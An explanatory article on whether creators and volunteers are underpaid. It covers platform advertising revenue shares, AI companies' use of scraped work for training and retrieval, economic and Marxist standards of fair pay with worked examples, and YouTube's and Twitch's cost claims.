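# Are creators and volunteers underpaid? Advertising platforms, Wikipedia and AI training data

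## How do platforms and AI companies make money from other people's work?

Some of the largest internet companies make very little of the content people visit them for. YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X sell advertising around videos, pictures and posts that their users make, known as user-generated content. More recently, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have trained AI models partly on the same material, and they charge for access to the models.

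A *contributor* is anyone, paid or unpaid, whose work a platform or an AI company uses in these ways. Contributors fall into four groups, which differ mainly in what they have agreed to and what they can expect in return.

Creators publish to build an audience and usually hope to earn from it. Some have a revenue-share contract, which gives them a fraction of the platform's advertising or subscription income. YouTube says its revenue-share scheme, the YouTube Partner Program, has over 3 million creators.

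Many more people post holiday videos, restaurant reviews and answers in Reddit threads without pay. Platforms can also run ads beside their work. YouTube reserves the right to place ads on any video, and a channel outside its Partner Program receives none of the money from them.

Volunteers write for non-commercial projects and expect no pay. The best known are Wikipedia's editors. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia, sells no advertising, so it has no advertising income to share. But volunteers publish under a free licence that lets anyone, including companies, reuse the text on conditions such as giving credit.

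The last group is reporters, novelists, photographers, programmers and bloggers whose work is on the public web. AI companies copy this work in bulk with automated programs called crawlers, a practice known as scraping. These people often have no account or contract with the company that copies their work. One person can belong to several groups, as when an AI company scrapes the transcripts of a YouTube creator who already has a revenue share.

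### One advertising payment, step by step

Suppose a coffee company wants to advertise on YouTube, which Google owns. It tells Google what it will pay for and how much. For a video ad, it can set a target price per view. For ads on other websites where Google sells space, Google's *Media purchase options on the Display Network* recommends paying per thousand showings if the advertiser mainly wants people to notice its brand. Each time an ad space opens, Google runs an auction to decide which ad fills it, according to its *Understanding bidding basics*.

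However advertisers bid, YouTube reports the price to creators as a CPM ("cost per mille"), which is what an advertiser pays for a thousand impressions, or showings of an ad. The price varies because many advertisers bid more just before holidays, and bids are higher for viewers in some countries than in others.

Many views carry no ad. The video may be unsuitable for advertisers, the viewer may have a paid subscription or have just seen an ad, or no advertiser may want that viewer. YouTube's *Understand ad revenue analytics* gives an example in which 5,000 views produce 2,000 ad impressions, because 1,000 views had one ad, 500 had two and 3,500 had none.

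Keep that proportion and make the numbers rounder. A video with 100,000 views produces 40,000 impressions. At a CPM of $10, advertisers pay $400. YouTube passes 55% of it, $220, to the creator and keeps $180. (Strictly, the 55% applies to net revenue, and the example treats the whole $400 as net.)

Creators usually watch a different number, the RPM ("revenue per mille"), which is what they earn per thousand views. Here it is $2.20, which is 78% less than the advertiser's $10, partly because YouTube keeps 45 cents of every dollar and partly because some views have no ads. Any comparison of creators' pay with advertising prices has to allow for those views.

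YouTube adds a month's final earnings to the creator's account between the 7th and 12th of the next month and pays between the 21st and 26th if the balance has reached $100. *YouTube tests reduced payment threshold for creators* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports a trial of a $20 minimum. A small channel with a tenth of the views in the example earns $22 a month, so it would reach $20 in the first month but takes five months to reach $100.

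### What the main platforms pay

The 55% rate applies to ads on ordinary long videos. YouTube also pays creators 70% of net revenue from channel memberships and from viewers' paid messages and tips.

YouTube shares ad revenue differently for Shorts, its brief vertical videos. Ads in the Shorts feed run between videos, so they do not belong to any one creator, and YouTube pools the revenue from them each month. It sets part of this money aside for music licensing and allocates the rest, called the Creator Pool, among participating creators according to their share of views in each country. It then pays each creator 45% of their allocation.

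In YouTube's example, ads bring in £100,000 in a country where Shorts have collected 100 million views. A fifth of the Shorts use one music track, and half the revenue from those, £10,000, goes to music, leaving £90,000 in the pool. A creator with 1 million views, 1% of the total, is allocated £900 and receives 45% of it, £405. Since 1% of the original ad revenue was £1,000, the creator's effective share is 40.5%. The example assumes that every view went to a Short by a creator in the scheme. YouTube spends the revenue from all other Shorts on music or keeps it, so that money never enters the pool.

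Creators also earn a share of subscriptions to YouTube Premium, which removes the ads. YouTube puts 30% of net Premium revenue into a pool for creators, or 60% for the more limited Premium Lite, and says these figures account for its running costs and its payments to music partners. Creators then receive the usual share of the pool, 55% for long videos and 45% for Shorts. If subscribers watched only long videos, $10 of net Premium revenue would put $3 into the pool, and creators would receive $1.65. YouTube says partners earn more, on average, from a Premium subscriber than they did when the same viewer watched ads.

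On its page about its impact in the United States, YouTube says that 55% of advertising and subscription revenue goes to creators, artists and media companies. Under these rules, that figure is right for ads on long videos but too high for Shorts. For subscriptions, it is right only if it is calculated as a share of the pool, or if payments to the music industry make up the difference.

Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming site, replaced a flat rate per thousand ad views with 55% of the revenue from each ad, and estimated that the change would raise the ad pay rate by 50–150% for the vast majority of its creators (Twitch, 2022). Anyone can stream there, but Amazon Ads says that only streamers who reach the Affiliate or Partner level receive advertising revenue. Affiliates, the junior level, get the 55% if they run more than three minutes of ads an hour (Twitch, 2023). Streamers' standard share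 of subscription revenue is 50%. Some get 70%, and Twitch has removed a rule that cut them back to 50% once they passed $100,000 a year (Twitch, 2024).

TikTok, Meta and X do not promise creators a fixed share of advertising revenue. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) lists originality, how long people watch, how well a video matches popular searches, and likes, comments and shares as factors that raise a video's reward. An account's value to advertisers also counts. The announcement gives no weights for these factors. Only videos longer than a minute qualify. When Fortune (2023) asked about the previous program's formula, a TikTok spokesperson replied that it used "average gross revenue and qualified views", which is not enough information for a creator to check a payment.

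Meta tested a revenue share for Facebook Reels, its short videos, in 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported the switch to payment by performance a year later. Today Facebook (2026) pays according to "qualified views", which exclude repeat views and views of under five seconds. Watch time, audience reactions, originality and the viewer's region can change the amount. Some creators can instead get a guaranteed sum through Meta's *Creator Fast Track* (2026), which offers $1,000 a month for three months to people with at least 100,000 followers on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and $3,000 to those with more than a million.

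X closed its Revenue Sharing scheme in September 2026. Its replacement, the *Original Content Rewards Program*, counts only main-feed impressions from subscribers to X's paid tiers when calculating creators' pay. Creators must also subscribe to take part. Reddit's Contributor Program, introduced in 2023, pays eligible users for the awards other readers buy for their posts.

The conditions for joining vary as much as the rates:

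| Platform | Share of ad revenue | What a creator needs |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 55% on long videos; 45% of the pool allocation on Shorts | 1,000 subscribers, plus 4,000 watch hours in 12 months or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days |
| Twitch | 55% | Affiliate or Partner level |
| TikTok | No stated share | Age 18, 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in 30 days |
| Facebook | No stated share | An invitation |
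| X | No stated share | Age 18, a paid subscription, 500 verified followers, 500,000 feed impressions from verified users in 90 days |

From 1 February 2027, YouTube will require new applicants to have 8,000 watch hours or 20 million Shorts views, double the present figures. Existing members will keep their place, but to earn from Shorts in any month they will need 10 million Shorts views over a recent 90-day period. A creator with a steady 1 million Shorts views a month would reach only about 3 million in that period and receive no share of Shorts revenue. YouTube plans bonuses for creators below this threshold, and expects to pay creators more in total in 2027 than in 2026. According to The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026), TikTok and YouTube both set their thresholds to admit fewer creators because too many were drawing on the money.

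### Training and retrieval

AI companies use the same work in two ways, and neither one sets off the chain of payments described above.

The first is training. A company gathers a very large amount of text, images, sound or video, called training data, partly by scraping. To train a language model, a program gives the model a stretch of text and has it predict the next fragment, which is a word or part of a word. The program compares the prediction with what the writer wrote and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. The trained model is a set of numbers rather than a library of documents, although models can sometimes reproduce passages they were trained on. The company then sells subscriptions or charges other businesses for each use.

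A YouTube creator's share of advertising revenue depends on people watching the videos and advertisers paying to reach them. Advertisers gain nothing when a crawler copies a transcript, and YouTube excludes views by automated bots when it calculates payments for Shorts. An AI company that trains a model on the transcript earns money later, from customers who may never see the original work, and there is no record of whose writing contributed to which answer.

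Retrieval happens after training, when someone asks a question. A model's training data stops at some date, so for recent or detailed questions the AI product searches the web, fetches the text of several pages and gives it to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from that text, often with links. The maker of a page can earn from ads in the usual way only if the reader follows a link, because the ad auction runs when the page opens. In the earlier example, the creator loses $2.20 for every thousand people who would have watched the video but stop at the answer.

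Some AI products, such as Google's search summaries, carry advertising. The company that shows the answer receives that money, and no general rule like YouTube's 55% share requires it to share the money with the people who wrote the pages the answer draws on. Some publishers have signed licences that pay them, but most individual contributors have no such deal.

Critics of these arrangements say that platforms and AI companies would have little to sell without contributors, who receive too little of the proceeds, or none. Defenders reply that storing the work, finding it an audience and selling the advertising are expensive. They add that people who post or edit without pay get other things they value, and that leaving out any one person's work would barely change a model. The two sides also mean different things by "underpaid".

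## What would it mean for a contributor to be underpaid?

Someone is underpaid if they receive less than they ought to, so any complaint about pay depends on some idea of the right amount. For an employee, the obvious benchmark is often the going rate for the job. There is no going rate for a restaurant review, a Wikipedia edit or a blog post in a model's training data, and YouTube itself chose creators' 55% share of ad revenue.

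Writers have proposed several standards for judging whether contributors are underpaid. Marxist critics start from the hours people put in. Some economists ask what platforms would pay if they had to compete for contributors. Others ask how much a person's work adds to a platform's earnings, or what it would cost to produce equivalent work. A creator can be underpaid by one standard and overpaid by another.

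### Free labour

Online contributors were making this complaint before YouTube existed. In early 1999, seven people who had hosted chat rooms without pay for the internet company America Online (AOL) asked the US Department of Labor to investigate whether the company owed them back wages. AOL had about 15,000 volunteers at the time, down from more than 30,000 in 1996, when they helped it bring in at least $7 million a month, or roughly $230 per volunteer.

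The case appears in *Free Labor* (Terranova 2003), an influential essay by the media theorist Tiziana Terranova, who used "free" to mean both unpaid and freely given. She counted building websites, modifying software and writing to mailing lists as labour, because websites need a constant supply of new material to keep visitors coming back. She described this labour as "enjoyed and exploited" at the same time. AOL's hosts worked partly because they liked making things and talking to people, and AOL made money from their work.

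But Terranova also wrote that free labour is "not necessarily exploited labor". She did not think anyone had exploited the members of the early online communities, who gave their time willingly in exchange for the pleasure of conversation. Her essay has no rule for deciding when enjoyment stops being enough, so it is more useful for describing how internet companies get their content than for judging whether contributors are underpaid. A later critique, *From Terranova to Terra Firma*, faults her for neglecting the power relations behind this work.

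The media scholar Christian Fuchs measures exploitation with a rule from Marx. Marx measured the value of a product by the labour time needed to make it, and the rate of exploitation is unpaid labour time divided by paid labour time. If a wage covers five hours of an eight-hour day, the rate is three divided by five, or 60%. In *With or Without Marx?*, Fuchs (2012) applied this to Facebook, whose users spent 10.5 billion minutes a day on the site in January 2011. Over a year that comes to about 64 billion hours, the working time of 35 million full-time employees. Facebook paid for none of it, so the divisor is zero, and Fuchs called the rate of exploitation infinite.

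Adam Arvidsson and Eleanor Colleoni had already objected to this reasoning. They pointed out that Facebook's profit in 2010 was $355 million, or about 70 cents per user, which is far from infinite. Fuchs replied that they had confused value, which Marx measured in hours of work, with price, which is measured in money. In his view, a company exploits people when it takes their unpaid work, even if it never sells what they made.

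That answer follows from Fuchs's definitions, though Kangal (2016), in *The Karl Marx Problem in Contemporary New Media Economy*, argues that Fuchs misapplies Marx's theory. The larger problem is that an infinite rate carries little information, because it is the same for someone who looks at Facebook once a year and someone who runs a support group there every evening, and paying either of them one cent would make it finite. Fuchs's 64 billion hours also include time spent reading other people's posts, which he counts as work because Facebook earns advertising revenue from it.

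Facebook made a profit of $1 billion in 2011. If it had given all of that to its users, they would have earned about 1.6 cents for each hour they spent using it. So although those hours are good evidence that Facebook depended on its users, they are poor evidence that it could have paid them much.

### Pay held down by monopsony power

Economists who think contributors are underpaid tend to blame a lack of competition. A buyer with no rivals, called a monopsonist, can pay too little. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier calls the largest platforms "siren servers". He and Weyl describe them as monopsonist buyers of data in *Should we treat data as labor?*. People join the platform that other people already use, so new platforms struggle to compete and contributors have few other places to go.

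Suppose a platform pays 100 creators $10 each and would have to offer $11 to attract one more. If everyone must get the same rate, adding that creator costs the platform $111, because it pays the new creator $11 and each of the others another $1. So it will turn away a creator whose work would bring in $50. It ends up with fewer creators and pays them less than their work is worth to it. A platform with many rivals could not underpay creators this way, because they would leave for better offers.

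How far pay falls depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the amount of work rises when pay rises by 1%. In the textbook model, a monopsonist facing an elasticity of 1 pays half of what an extra unit of work brings in. At an elasticity of 0.5 it pays a third, and at 0.1 an eleventh.

Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl also co-wrote an academic paper with almost the same title. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. The experiment varied the pay at random and found elasticities well below 1. The people offering these tasks were small buyers, so the paper argues that a giant platform must have far more power. It also estimates even smaller elasticities for a Microsoft program that gives people loyalty points for searching with Bing.

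The Mechanical Turk result is more useful than the one on search loyalty points. People search because they want to find something, and points don't give them much more to look up, so we would expect a low elasticity even if the points were generous. Neither result measures how YouTube creators or Reddit users would respond to higher pay.

It is also unclear what contributors are paid now. In *Radical Markets*, Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner suggest that monopsony power may be holding the pay for data at zero, then immediately correct this to the value of the services and entertainment that people get from the platforms. That value is large for someone who relies on free email, maps and video hosting. Marxist critics answer that nobody can pay rent with access to Facebook. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object instead that the barter does not reward good contributions in particular.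 A person who writes careful product reviews gets the same free service as a person who only reads them.

The price of data can also be low without a monopsonist. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market in which each person's data reveals something about other people. Once your friends have given away enough to predict your habits, you have less reason to protect your own data, and its price falls. In this model, competition between platforms does not correct the problem and may make people worse off. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) finds a related effect when employers train AI on what workers know, because one worker's data strengthens the firm's bargaining position against the others. In both cases contributors undercut one another, and a second buyer would not necessarily raise the price.

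### The argument for "data as labor"

The monopsony claim is one step in a longer argument that companies should treat data at least partly as labour. By data, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues mean anything from a record of someone's searches to the videos and blog posts that people publish. They contrast their proposal with the present practice of treating data as capital, which belongs to whichever company collects it. Their case can be set out in five premises:

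1. Machine-learning systems get their abilities from examples of what people do, so the people who supply the examples help to make the product.
2. People would supply more and better examples if companies paid for them.
3. Extra data stays valuable even to a company that already has a lot, so in a competitive market contributors would receive more than a negligible share of the proceeds.
4. They receive little or nothing today because the early web taught people to expect everything to be free, and because a few companies have monopsony power.
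5. People ought to receive roughly what their work would earn in a competitive market.

It follows that contributors are underpaid.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but the authors accept that a model also needs computing power, programmers and a company that records and organises the data. Contributors have a claim to part of the proceeds, but the premise doesn't establish how large that part should be.

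For the second premise, the authors point to workarounds such as the language-learning service Duolingo and the reCAPTCHA security check, which have both obtained useful data from people using them for other purposes. The authors thought that buying data from the people with the most expertise would work better, and that not paying was holding AI back. Developers have since built very capable models largely from text they did not pay for. Paid data might have made the models even better, but not paying held AI back less than the authors feared.

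The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In ordinary statistics, extra data soon stops helping much. A pollster who has asked 10,000 people, for example, learns very little from one more. The paper replies that large amounts of data let a model attempt harder tasks, which it could not begin to learn from a few examples. If those tasks are also worth more money, the value of extra data might fall slowly or even rise. The paper offers this as a reason to doubt that contributors' fair share is negligible, and says that the right division depends on details nobody has yet measured.

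Even if they are right about data in bulk, any one person's data may not be worth much. Weyl has since criticised this part of his own work. In *Why I Am not a Market Radical* (Weyl, 2020), he writes that most data is social, so individuals cannot meaningfully own it. A photograph of a birthday party is about everyone there, and it is unclear which of them a company should pay. He also thinks *Radical Markets* focused too much on dividing the money and too little on privacy and who controls the flow of information.

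Some of the evidence for the fourth premise concerns the companies' payrolls. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had market values similar to or greater than Walmart's, but between a tenth and a hundredth as many workers. The authors roughly estimate that the share of these companies' income that went to wages was only a small fraction of the 60–70% traditional in the wider economy. A share that low would be equally consistent with a company failing to pay its data suppliers, owning a lot of software and machinery, or overcharging its advertisers.

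The fifth premise is a moral claim that the paper does not defend at length. Many people would accept it for wages, but it is less clearly true for someone who posts a joke. The most obvious objection to the proposal is that posting a joke is not work.

### Is contributing work?

In *Is Data Labor?* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2025), the business ethicist Julian David Jonker offers an answer to that objection. The legal scholar Xiyin Tang relies on it in *Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism* (Tang, 2026). Jonker distinguishes two conceptions of labour, which give different results.

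One is the everyday or "folk" conception of work. Jonker imagines an investment analyst who is playing a video game to relax when her family calls her to dinner. If she says she is busy, her spouse can reasonably reply that she is only playing. If a professional player is practising the same move, his spouse may complain that he works at dinner time but can't reasonably deny that he is busy. On this conception, work is an activity that we allow to take priority over others because it is necessary and takes effort. We think it deserves pay and recognition for the same reasons.

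Most behavioural data fits that standard poorly. A professor who types a query into a search engine is working for the university, and few people would say she is also working for the search company, even though it learns from her clicks. Jonker thinks this is why the idea of data as labour strikes so many people as odd.

His article is mainly about data of this kind, and its result does not apply to every contributor. Someone who spends a week filming and editing a YouTube video looks much more like the professional player. A Wikipedia editor checking sources is making an effort to produce something useful, paid or not. The everyday conception is therefore a reason against paying for clicks and casual posts, but only a weak one against paying creators.

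The other conception, which Jonker calls political-economic, concerns how workers and employers bargain. Most people need a steady income and must sell their labour to get it. A company can usually manage without any one worker more easily than the worker can manage without the job. And since no contract can list every task in advance, the employer has a good deal of discretion over what the job involves. Much of labour law exists to protect people in that position.

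Jonker argues that internet users are in a similar position. Nearly all of them hand over data to some platform, and one person leaving hardly affects it. The platform's terms usually allow it to reuse the data later for purposes the person may never have considered. For example, data collected from Facebook for academic research was used to profile voters for Donald Trump's campaign. Jonker concludes that regulators should treat data as labour and look to labour-law institutions, such as unions and strikes, for remedies.

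Jonker and the defenders of the platforms agree that one user's data is worth almost nothing to a large platform, but they draw opposite conclusions. Anyone who thinks people should be paid what their own work adds will conclude that almost nothing is a fair price. Jonker thinks it leaves users unable to bargain, because a platform loses almost nothing when one of them leaves. He also doubts that competition would help much, since a user would be as dispensable to each of ten platforms as to one.

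Unequal bargaining power is a reason to suspect that contributors' terms are bad, but it does not give a figure for how much they are underpaid. The comparison with employment is also weaker for some contributors than for others. Losing a job can mean losing a home, whereas someone who gives up Facebook mostly loses touch with people.

That difference shrinks when a creator lives on platform income. Tang argues that professional creators now resemble Uber drivers and delivery workers, because an algorithm they cannot inspect determines what they earn. *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (Li, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) defines data labour broadly, as activity that produces digital records useful for generating capital, even if the people doing it don't know it. It allows for differences between contributors by sorting data labour by six characteristics, including how easily a company could replace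 the contributor and how much the activity overlaps with the contributor's livelihood. An illustrator whose drawings train an image generator and a driver whose phone reports traffic are both doing data labour, but the illustrator has much more to lose.

### Pay compared with contribution

The remaining standards produce figures, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose a video platform carries three equally popular creators. It would earn 100 a month from advertising with one of them, 170 with two and 210 with all three. Each additional creator adds less because some viewers would have watched the others anyway. Hosting costs 60 regardless of the number of creators, and without any creators the platform earns nothing and shuts down. Each creator could leave and earn 20 alone.

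The platform pays out 55% of its advertising revenue, 115.5 in total or 38.5 for each creator. It keeps 94.5, and has 34.5 left after paying for hosting.

The easiest comparison is with the **outside option**, the 20 that a creator could earn by leaving. At 38.5 the creators get nearly twice that, so they have good reason to stay. But this is a low bar, and a platform can clear it just by being the only one. Suppose an identical rival opened with no creators. It could sign one of them, earn 100, pay 60 for hosting and still offer up to 40. The creators' outside option would double without any change in their videos. (A real newcomer would not have the audience to earn 100 at once, which is how network effects protect the incumbent.)

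**Marginal contribution** is what the platform would lose if one creator left. Its revenue would drop from 210 to 170 and its hosting bill would stay the same, so each creator's marginal contribution is 40. By this standard, each is underpaid by 1.5. Economists like the measure because, in the textbook account of a competitive labour market, employers keep hiring until the last worker adds only as much revenue as that worker costs to employ. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues wanted to pay people for data on this basis, using statistical estimates of how much each piece of data improves a model's predictions.

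One problem with paying creators their marginal contribution is that it depends on who else is on the platform. If there were only two creators, each would be worth 170 minus 100, or 70. Paying them both would take 140, leaving 30 for a hosting bill of 60. If a fourth creator instead joined the original three and revenue rose from 210 to 235, each of the four would be worth 25 at the margin. The platform would then pay creators 100 in total, down from 120, even though it was earning more and nobody's work had got worse.

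The answer also depends on how many creators are assumed to leave. If one leaves, the platform loses 40, but if all three leave together, it loses 210. With millions of contributors the gap is far larger, and much of the argument about AI training data is about whether to use the loss from one contributor leaving or from all of them leaving together.

**Replacement cost** is what it would cost to have the work made again. If the platform could commission equally popular videos for 30 each, 38.5 would look generous. Replacement cost is often easier to estimate than a contribution to revenue, and researchers have tried to estimate it for Wikipedia and for training data. But it doesn't measure what the work earns, and a video made in an afternoon may earn far more than an expensive one. The method also assumes that viewers would accept the substitute.

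What a contributor adds can depend on who else has already joined. The **Shapley value**, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, accounts for this by averaging over every order in which the parties could join. If the platform and the three creators join the venture one at a time, each is credited with whatever their arrival adds to the total, after hosting costs. Each party's Shapley value is the average of its credits across all 24 possible orders.

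Take any one of the creators:

| Who has already joined when the creator arrives | Number of orders | What the creator adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not the platform | 12 | 20 |
| The platform alone | 2 | 100 − 60 = 40 |
| The platform and one other creator | 4 | 170 − 100 = 70 |
| The platform and both other creators | 6 | 210 − 170 = 40 |

In the top row the platform has not yet joined, so the creator adds only the 20 that anyone can earn alone. In the next row the creator brings in 100, but hosting also starts and costs 60. In the rows after that, hosting is already paid for.

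Multiplying each amount by its number of orders gives 240, 80, 280 and 240, which add up to 840. Dividing by 24 gives 35, the amount each creator should receive. The three creators should therefore receive 105 of the 150 that remains after hosting, and the platform should receive 45. Each creator receives 38.5 and is therefore overpaid by 3.5.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four attractive properties. The payments add up to exactly the total available, which marginal contributions need not do. Parties who always add the same amount receive the same amount, and a party who never adds anything receives nothing. If the same parties run two separate ventures, each party's payment when the two are treated as one equals the sum of its payments from each.

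The rule is very hard to apply outside a simple example. It requires knowing what every possible combination of contributors would earn, and nearly all of those combinations will never exist. Twenty creators can form more than a million combinations, and YouTube shares revenue with millions of creators. The shares also depend on who counts as a party to the venture. The calculation here leaves out advertisers and viewers, and including them would change everyone's share.

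Someone who thinks platforms are too powerful will have a more basic objection. The creators' dependence on the platform counts as a contribution by the platform in the Shapley value, but a critic of monopsony would call it the source of the problem. If hosting were free, a creator who joins the platform alone would add 100 instead of 40. The total over the 24 orders would rise from 840 to 960, and each creator's Shapley value from 35 to 40. The platform's share would rise from 45 to 90, even though it would have no costs, because the creators cannot reach the advertisers without it.

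The creators' pay of 38.5 now compares with the three calculated standards as follows:

| Standard | If hosting costs 60 | If hosting is free |
|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 20, so overpaid by 18.5 | 20, so overpaid by 18.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 40, so underpaid by 1.5 | 40, so underpaid by 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 35, so overpaid by 3.5 | 40, so underpaid by 1.5 |

The creators make the same videos and receive the same money in both columns, but whether they are underpaid by the Shapley standard depends on how much the platform pays for hosting.

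## Do platforms' costs justify the share of advertising revenue they keep?

Platforms defend their share mainly by citing the cost of running the service. YouTube is the most useful platform for testing this defense, because it states the rate it pays creators and publishes its total payouts. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports YouTube's advertising revenue every quarter but not its costs or profit, so the answer depends partly on outside estimates.

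### How much YouTube pays out

YouTube says it paid over $100 billion to creators, artists and media companies from 2022 to 2025. In those years its annual advertising revenue grew from $29.2 billion to $40.4 billion, and the figures in Alphabet's annual reports add up to $137.3 billion. (Growth has since slowed. Advertising brought in $11.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 9% on a year earlier, according to Rijo (2026), in *YouTube ad revenue gains 9% to $11.2bn, its slowest growth of 2026*.)

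The payout equals 73% of the advertising revenue, more than the 55% that YouTube promises creators on long videos, but it also includes money from subscriptions. If every ad had run on a long video by a member of the Partner Program, 55% of the advertising revenue would have been only $75.5 billion. The other $24.5 billion or more must have come from other revenue, unless some media and music companies have much better terms than ordinary creators. That is possible, since Alphabet pays some content providers a flat fee or an amount per subscriber.

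According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the company records most YouTube ad revenue before deducting creators' share. It treats payments for videos on its advertising and subscription services as a single type of cost, so nobody outside the company can separate the advertising payments from the subscription payments.

A better estimate uses all of YouTube's revenue. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *Q4 earnings call* that advertising and subscriptions together brought in more than $60 billion in 2025. The research firm MoffettNathanson put the 2024 total at $54.2 billion, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Could Be Worth $550 Billion*. About $18 billion of that came from sources other than advertising. If those sources brought in between nothing and $18 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, YouTube's revenue over the four years was between $175 billion and $211 billion.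 The payout was then between 47% and 57% of that revenue, or slightly more if YouTube paid out well over $100 billion.

YouTube TV makes even this range uncertain. It is a paid bundle of television channels with more than 10 million subscribers, by MoffettNathanson's estimate, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Is the World’s Largest Media Company, MoffettNathanson Says*. YouTube does not say whether the $100 billion includes the fees it pays those channels. If the fees are included, the people who make videos for YouTube received a smaller share than the range suggests, but if they are not, YouTube TV's revenue should be subtracted from the total, which makes that share larger.

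YouTube also does not say how much went to the music industry. It gave the figure for its total 2025 payout to Oxford Economics, a consultancy that studies YouTube's economic impact for the company. Oxford Economics then had to estimate how much went to creators, media companies and music companies, using a survey and published figures on music revenue, according to its report *YouTube's Creator Economy Impact*.

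### How unequally creators earn

An even split of $25 billion a year among the Partner Program's 3 million creators would give each about $8,300. The real average must be lower, because record labels and television companies receive part of the money, and the typical creator earns far less than the average. Mathias Bärtl found in *YouTube channels, uploads and views* (2018) that about 3% of channels got 85% of the views in YouTube's first decade. Earnings are probably even more concentrated, because ad income rises with views and channels too small for the Partner Program get none of it.

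A channel can be high in this distribution and still lose money. In The Media Leader's *If YouTube is TV’s future, creators need a better deal*, the columnist Omar Oakes describes the finances of Carla Lalli Music, a cookbook author with 231,503 subscribers. Her videos got 18 million views in three years. She spent $3,500 on each video, or $14,000 a month, but earned between $1,799 and $7,544 a month from ads, and she gave up the channel.

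Music blamed YouTube's share, saying that it charged advertisers $29 per thousand views and passed on about $10, keeping roughly two dollars for every one it paid out. But the $29 is almost certainly the CPM, which leaves out the many views without an ad. With a 55% share, a creator gets $15.95 of every $29. At that rate, a creator would earn $10 per thousand views if YouTube showed about 63 ads for every 100 views.

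A larger share of the advertising revenue would not have saved the channel either. Even if YouTube had passed on all of it, her best month would have brought in about $13,700, slightly less than her costs. Advertising alone could not cover the cost of videos of that quality with an audience of that size.

Most professional creators have other income. EMARKETER's *YouTube creators sign AI licensing contracts to cash in on unused footage*, from early 2025, includes a forecast that platform payouts would make up about 23.5% of social media creators' revenue. The rest comes from sources such as sponsors, who pay creators directly to mention a product, and sales of creators' own goods. The figure covers social media creators in general and does not separate sponsors from the other sources.

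The platform's rate matters less than it seems to when creators earn most of their income outside advertising. Oakes suggests that creators should demand 70% of ad revenue instead of 55%, which would raise their ad income by 27%. For a creator who gets 23.5% of their income from advertising, total income would rise by about 6%.

Defenders can add that sponsors pay for an audience the platform helped find, and that it hosts the sponsored video for free. Critics can reply that creators spend time looking for sponsors because advertising pays so little. Both points can be true, but we can't work out from either what the advertising rate should be.

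YouTube prefers to talk about the whole economy around its videos. Oxford Economics estimates that this economy added $60 billion to US output in 2025 and supported 540,000 full-time jobs. Tubefilter's *YouTube says it contributed $60 billion to the U.S. GDP in 2025* (2026) connects the publicity with YouTube's appeal against a verdict that held it liable for teenagers' social media addiction. Oxford Economics calls its results "gross", meaning it does not subtract what the same people would have produced in other work. Even a net figure would not show whether creators are paid fairly, because a large industry could grow up around a platform that underpaid everyone in it.

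### What the platform's share pays for

YouTube converts each uploaded video into several versions so that it will play on an old phone with a weak connection as well as on a large television. It stores these versions in its data centres and sends one to the viewer each time somebody plays the video. Converting and storing a video costs money even if nobody watches it, and the cost of delivery grows with the audience.

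YouTube also has to keep some videos off the site. Software checks uploads for material that breaks the rules, and employees review difficult cases. A separate system, Content ID, compares uploads with recordings supplied by copyright owners, who can then block a matching video or collect its ad revenue.

Recommendation software chooses what to show each viewer, so creators without subscribers can reach strangers. Google also has to find advertisers and build the tools they use. In Alphabet's *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2025), Mohan said that one type of ad campaign produced 26% more sales or other results per dollar than a year earlier. If advertisers respond by bidding more, creators receive 55% of the increase.

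Alphabet does not report any of these costs separately for YouTube. Its report for 2025 lists $102.6 billion under "other cost of revenues", which combines payments for videos with the costs of servers, energy, content reviewers and making Pixel phones. It lists the costs of sales staff and engineers elsewhere, also for the whole company.

Twitch has been more specific about its costs. In September 2022 its president, Dan Clancy, wrote to streamers to explain why it would not give every streamer 70% of subscription revenue. In the letter, which Shacknews reprints in *Twitch is cutting subscription revenue for top streamers*, Clancy wrote that live video costs more than $1,000 a month for a streamer who has 100 viewers at a time and broadcasts for 200 hours a month. Those viewers watch a total of 20,000 hours, so the cost is about 5 cents per hour watched.

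If a subscription cost $5 and Twitch kept half, it would need 400 subscriptions a month to cover that $1,000. If it kept 30%, it would need 667. Few streamers with 100 viewers at a time have that many subscribers, although Twitch also earns money from ads.

But Clancy had used the prices that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's computing business, charges outside customers, and had not disclosed what Twitch spent. Streamers pointed out that Amazon owns both companies, Digiday reported. A public price includes the seller's profit and leaves out any discount for a very large customer, so the true cost was probably lower. There was still a cost, because Amazon could have sold the same capacity to someone else.

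Clancy also argued that streamers' effective share was higher than the headline rate, at about 65%, if the free subscriptions that come with Amazon Prime were counted. According to PC Gamer's *Twitch refuses to give streamers a better deal, despite pressure from users*, Twitch said streamers earned three times as much from an hour of viewing as they had five years before. But Twitch's own income from an hour of viewing may have tripled too, in which case streamers' share had not improved.

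The best evidence for Twitch's defence is that it was still hoping to become profitable, as Fortune (2022) reported, even though it kept half of subscription revenue. It was broadcasting 2.5 million hours of live video a day.

YouTube's costs must be much lower than the price Clancy quoted. In the coffee advertiser example, YouTube kept $1.80 for every thousand views. If each view lasted ten minutes, a thousand views would be 167 hours of watching, which would cost $8.33 at Clancy's price. YouTube would lose money on nearly everything it showed if it paid that much. To break even in the example, it has to cover all its costs with about 1 cent per hour of watching.

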